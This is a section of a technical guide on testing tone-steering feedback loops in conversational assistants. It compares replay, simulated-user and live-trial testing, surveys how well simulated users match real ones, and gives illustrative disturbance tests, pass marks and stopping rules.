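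## Testing the loop before and after release

The easiest way to test a new steering rule is replay, which means running the rule on logged conversations to see how it would have behaved. But replay can make an unstable system look safe, because it opens the feedback loop by keeping the users' messages the same whatever the assistant does.

Suppose a team has logged the user from the running example (a = 0.8, b = 0.5) at a gain of 0.8, and now replays the same four messages at gains from 1 to 4:

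| Gain k | Intensity in the replay | Steering in the replay | Intensity with a live user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 4, 1.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 4, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 2 | 4, 1.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 8, 3.2, 1.3, 0.5 | 4, −0.8, 0.2, 0.0 |
| 3 | 4, 1.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 12, 4.8, 1.9, 0.8 | 4, −2.8, 2.0, −1.4 |
| 4 | 4, 1.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 16, 6.4, 2.6, 1.0 | 4, −4.8, 5.8, −6.9 |

At a gain of 4, a live user would swing further on every turn, but the replay makes that gain look safe. The logged user calmed down under the old gain, so the replayed steering starts strong and fades. Replay is just as misleading for the user who reacts against steering (b = −0.15). At k = 0.8, that user's intensity falls by 8% a turn. At k = 2.4, a live user would become 16% more heated each turn, but the log still shows the 8% fall.

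When a system has separate modes, replaying recorded scores can make a remedy look better than it is. The scores of the user whose mode flipped on every turn alternated between 3.33 and 4.67. If a team replays those scores through a rule that enters careful mode at 5 and leaves it below 3, the mode never changes. With a live user, the same rule switches modes every second turn, as the previous section showed.

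Replay suits questions about the assistant alone. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) alters a model's earlier replies in recorded conversations to see how those replies affect the final result, and says that the measured effects exclude any later change in the user. The same limit applies to Brandt's smoothing test and to the replayed conversations of Lu and colleagues.

### What replay and live tests measure

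Replay and live tests can rank two systems differently even with unlimited data. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with two models that draft emails. Every user starts with a routine request, and both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time. Model A's drafts are mostly generic, while model B's are mostly excellent, which encourages B's users to return with harder requests. On the second turn, A gets 80 routine requests and 10 hard ones and succeeds on 83%, while B gets 10 routine and 80 hard and succeeds on 72%. Over both turns, A scores 87% and B 81%, although B is as good as A on routine requests and better on hard ones.

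A live test of steering can mislead in the same way. If a careful tone makes people comfortable disclosing more, the system will receive more distressed messages and its average score will look worse. Li recommends reporting the mix of messages alongside the results for each type. The paper also gives a condition that guarantees the same ranking from both tests. The difference on a shared set of messages must be large compared with how much the new model changes the messages and how unevenly it performs. Steering will often fail to meet this condition because its purpose is to change what the user says next.

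*MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides both static and interactive tests for model routers. For the static test, nine models answered every turn of 3,996 recorded conversations, and a judge model rated the answers. A router gets the rating of whichever model it picks, but its choices can't affect later messages because the conversations were already recorded. In the interactive test, a simulated user reads the chosen model's reply and then writes the next question or ends the conversation. A reply that asks for clarification can therefore lead to different later turns than one that completes the task.

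Xue and colleagues describe the interactive sessions but report no results from them. In their main experiments, the chosen model's reply becomes part of the history, but the user's next message still comes from the recording. The platform measures answer quality and cost, not mood or mode switching. A team could use it to test steering by adding a simulated user with a changing emotional state and counting the mode switches.

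A simulated user can react to the assistant's messages, but it may respond differently from a real user. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) formally separates this problem from that of logged contexts, which leave out the assistant's influence on later messages.

### Four stages of testing

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first and involve real users last:

1. Score several rewordings of the same message to measure the detector's noise.
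2. Replay logged conversations to find messages that the detector misreads, such as sarcasm, complaints about the assistant's tone and explicit statements of risk. This stage can't show that the loop is stable.
3. Run the complete system with simulated users who respond to steering.
4. Run a limited live trial with small random variations in steering and rules for stopping early.

The third stage needs several kinds of user, because each exposes a different fault. The values here are illustrative:

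| Simulated user | Behaviour | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | a = 0.8, b = 0.5 | Oscillation |
| Resists | a = 0.8, b = −0.15 | Escalation |
| Goes quiet | Intensity stays at 4, but messages become short and neutral once steering exceeds 2 units | Leaving careful mode too early |
| Recovers suddenly | Intensity drops to zero at a random turn | Lock-in and windup |

The team should also include more extreme simulated users, such as one who is very responsive (b = 1) and one who escalates even when the system doesn't steer (a = 1.25). For a system with modes, the simulator needs to replace b with the level at which the score settles in each mode.

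A language model can play these users, but it may not stick to the role. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TurnFlow* that a free-form simulator could drift from its scenario or disclose facts at the wrong time. In their simulator, one language model reads the assistant's reply, fixed rules decide how the user responds, and another language model step writes the message. In a steering test, the rules would also update the user's intensity. Reading the reply matters because an assistant told to be gentle may not write a gentle reply, and the user should react to what the assistant actually wrote.

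Simulated users like these test only the reactions the team has thought of. They can show that a rule fails with someone who resists, but not how many real users resist.

### How closely simulated users match people

Most evidence on realism comes from shopping, customer service and ordinary chatbot tasks. It suggests that simulated users are usually too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with general-purpose simulators. People used more accusatory language, while simulators often redirected the conversation politely. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with those of seven simulators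 and found that simulated users generally gave more positive feedback and often expressed joy.

Tests with simulated users can miss an escalation spiral if those users rarely complain about bad replies, because the steering system then has few complaints to overreact to. In *PersonaForge* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, real users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions.

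Simulators also tend to reveal too much at the start. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that the first message in real conversations covered 56% of what the user wanted on average, while simulators made by prompting general models revealed much more in theirs. Such simulators are a poor test of whether a system notices distress that emerges gradually.

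Users who withdraw are especially hard to simulate. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 real conversations between customers of a matchmaking service and an AI sales agent. At several points, a simulator read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator it could lose interest cut its average error to about a fifth. However, the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, because the simulated buyers were now too reluctant.

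This is good evidence that simulators understate resistance in that service. It is weaker evidence about how often customers stop replying, which the method couldn't measure because every comparison used a point where the real customer had written another message. Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that even the most realistic simulator overall, which was trained on real users' messages, was poor at deciding when to end a conversation.

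A team can't correct for this by assuming that real users are always more difficult. In *TRACER* (2026), the conversion rates of simulators built on general language models ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%, compared with 51.24% in a sample of real users balanced between those who converted and those who didn't. Better prompting may not help either. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, some behaviours became more realistic, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

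For testing feedback instability, it matters most whether simulated users respond to a change in the assistant as people do. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning shoppers to a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one. People's frustration ratings averaged 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the bad one. Simulators that drew on real conversations adapted to the unfamiliar assistant more realistically than one that used only a prompt, but all remained noticeably unlike people.

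A steering team could copy this design by building a simulator from normal-mode conversations and checking its predictions against real careful-mode conversations. None of these studies estimated the user gain b, so a simulator with realistic wording could still have a b that is too large or has the wrong sign.

Using several simulators reduces dependence on any one of them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found large differences between real users and 24 simulators, and combined pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour as a first step towards reducing those differences. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a subset of the tests, covering easy and hard cases, to see whether the conclusions hold.

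### Disturbances and pass marks

A test that only starts with an upset user and waits for them to calm down will miss many faults. The table applies four disturbances to the cooperative user at two gains, both well below the stability limit of 3.6 for fresh readings:

| Disturbance | Response at k = 0.8 | Response at k = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One false alarm: a single reading is 4 points too high | −1.6, −0.6, −0.3 | −4.8, 1.9, −0.8 |
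| Lasting change: something adds 1 point every turn | Settles 1.7 above target | Settles 0.7 above target |
| Sudden recovery: distress of 4 points vanishes between turns | −1.6, −0.6, −0.3 | −4.8, 1.9, −0.8 |
| Delayed reading: every reading arrives one turn late | Swings die out | Swings grow |

The higher gain does better only with the lasting change. The false alarm and the sudden recovery have the same effect here because in both cases the system applies 4 points' worth of steering to a user who doesn't need it. Their effects can differ if the system has memory, such as a running total of distress. After a real recovery, that total still includes all the earlier distress, whereas a false alarm adds only one bad reading.

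The measures below cover the main faults. All the limits are illustrative, and each applies separately to every relevant type of simulated user:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per 100 turns | Mode changes divided by turns, times 100, for a user whose true state is steady | 5 |
| Overshoot | Furthest distance past the target, as a share of the disturbance's size | 50% |
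| Turns to recover | Turns until the start of a run of three within 2 points of the target | 4 for a cooperative user; 5 more than without steering for a resisting user |
| Lock-in | Conversations still in careful mode ten turns after its cause has gone | 0 of 300 |
| Missed urgent cases | Explicit statements of serious risk that don't get the safety response in the next reply | 0 of 1,000 |

With a gain (k) of 0.8, the system overshoots by 40% after a false alarm, which passes the overshoot test. With a gain of 2.4, it overshoots by 120% and fails. The resisting user, who starts 4 points too heated, recovers in four turns without steering. At k = 0.8 recovery takes nine turns, which just passes, and at k = 2.4 the user never recovers unless the system backs off.

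In simulation, the team should calculate overshoot and recovery from the user's hidden intensity. If it uses the detector's readings instead, a user who goes quiet will appear to have recovered. A user who leaves while still upset should count as not recovered, because excluding those conversations from the results would make a system that drives people away look better.

A system has to pass all five tests because it can pass some by doing nothing. For example, a system that never enters careful mode never switches modes and can't get locked into it, but it misses every urgent case. Testers should also send urgent messages at difficult moments, such as just after the system returns to normal mode or the user overrides it.

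### Rare failures and small groups

A test that finds no lock-in in 300 independent conversations rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A service could therefore still have up to about 10,000 cases among a million weekly conversations. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without lock-in.

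The conversations also have to be able to show the fault. If the system enters careful mode in only 30 of the 300, only those 30 could have locked in, and the true rate among such conversations could be nearly 10%. Repeating almost the same script 300 times provides even less evidence, because the runs aren't independent.

As the section on escalation showed, averages can hide a spiral in a small group. They can even make the change that caused it look beneficial. Suppose 5% of users react against steering and the rest cooperate, and everyone starts 4 points too heated. Raising k from 0.8 to 1.6 has this effect:

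| Result | k = 0.8 | k = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average deviation over the next five turns, all users | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Reacting users' intensity after five turns | 2.6 | 4.9 |

The overall average falls by about two-thirds, even though the reacting users now spiral into escalation instead of slowly recovering. A team should therefore also look at the worst few percent of conversations.

Some conversations will seem to fail by chance, so it helps to check whether the same users have repeated failures. If 5% of conversations failed independently of the user, only one user in 8,000 would have three failures in three conversations. A much higher rate would suggest that the loop is unstable for particular users.

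### The live trial and later updates

The live trial should start with a small number of consenting users and a low gain. Short conversations with many people are usually more informative than long ones with a few. In Li's simplified linear model, the effect of conversation length depends on how strongly the last reply affects the user's message, multiplied by how strongly that message affects the next reply. If the product is below 1, longer conversations make the comparison between two systems more precise, but if it is above 1, the variance of the comparison grows exponentially with the number of turns.

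The team should write its stopping rules before the trial begins. One missed urgent case could be enough to pause the trial. For less serious faults, the team might, for example, stop if four or more of the first 100 conversations that enter careful mode lock in. This rule would stop a system with a true lock-in rate of 1% about 2% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% about 96% of the time.

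A team can also use logs from the trial to estimate how a different rule would have performed, by giving more weight to turns where the system happened to act as that rule would. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses this method with a health coach, but treats each turn as a separate decision and doesn't claim an unbiased estimate of long-term results. A promising rule would still need its own closed-loop test.

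A detector update can destabilise a loop without any change to the steering rule. Suppose the new version measures every deviation as 20% larger. This has the same effect as raising k by 20%, say from 1.6 to 1.92. The average user (b = 0.5) hardly notices, as their closed-loop factor goes from 0 to −0.16. For a very responsive user (b = 1), it goes from −0.8 to −1.12, so swings that used to shrink now grow. The detector's correlation with users' own ratings would stay exactly the same, so a standard accuracy check could miss the problem. Scoring a fixed set of messages with both versions would reveal it.

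A new language model can change b, because the same instruction or activation push may have a stronger or weaker effect on its replies. After either kind of update, the team should repeat the simulated tests with the old versions of the simulators, then release the change to a random share of users while the rest keep the old system. The main things to compare are:

- switches per 100 turns and the length of each stay in careful mode
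- conversations in which the reading and the steering rise together
- overrides, complaints about tone, and departures soon after a switch
- users' own ratings compared with the detector's readings
- missed urgent cases, which reviewers have to look for among messages that the detector did not flag

Data from the first few days may be unrepresentative. Li points out that users who have learned to avoid certain requests with an old model may not discover at once that a new one handles them well. People who became guarded with an oversensitive detector may also stay guarded after the team fixes it. But discarding the early data gives more weight to later messages, which the two systems have had more time to influence. The mix of messages needs monitoring too, since a fall in average measured distress after an update could mean that people feel better or that they have stopped telling the assistant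 how they feel.
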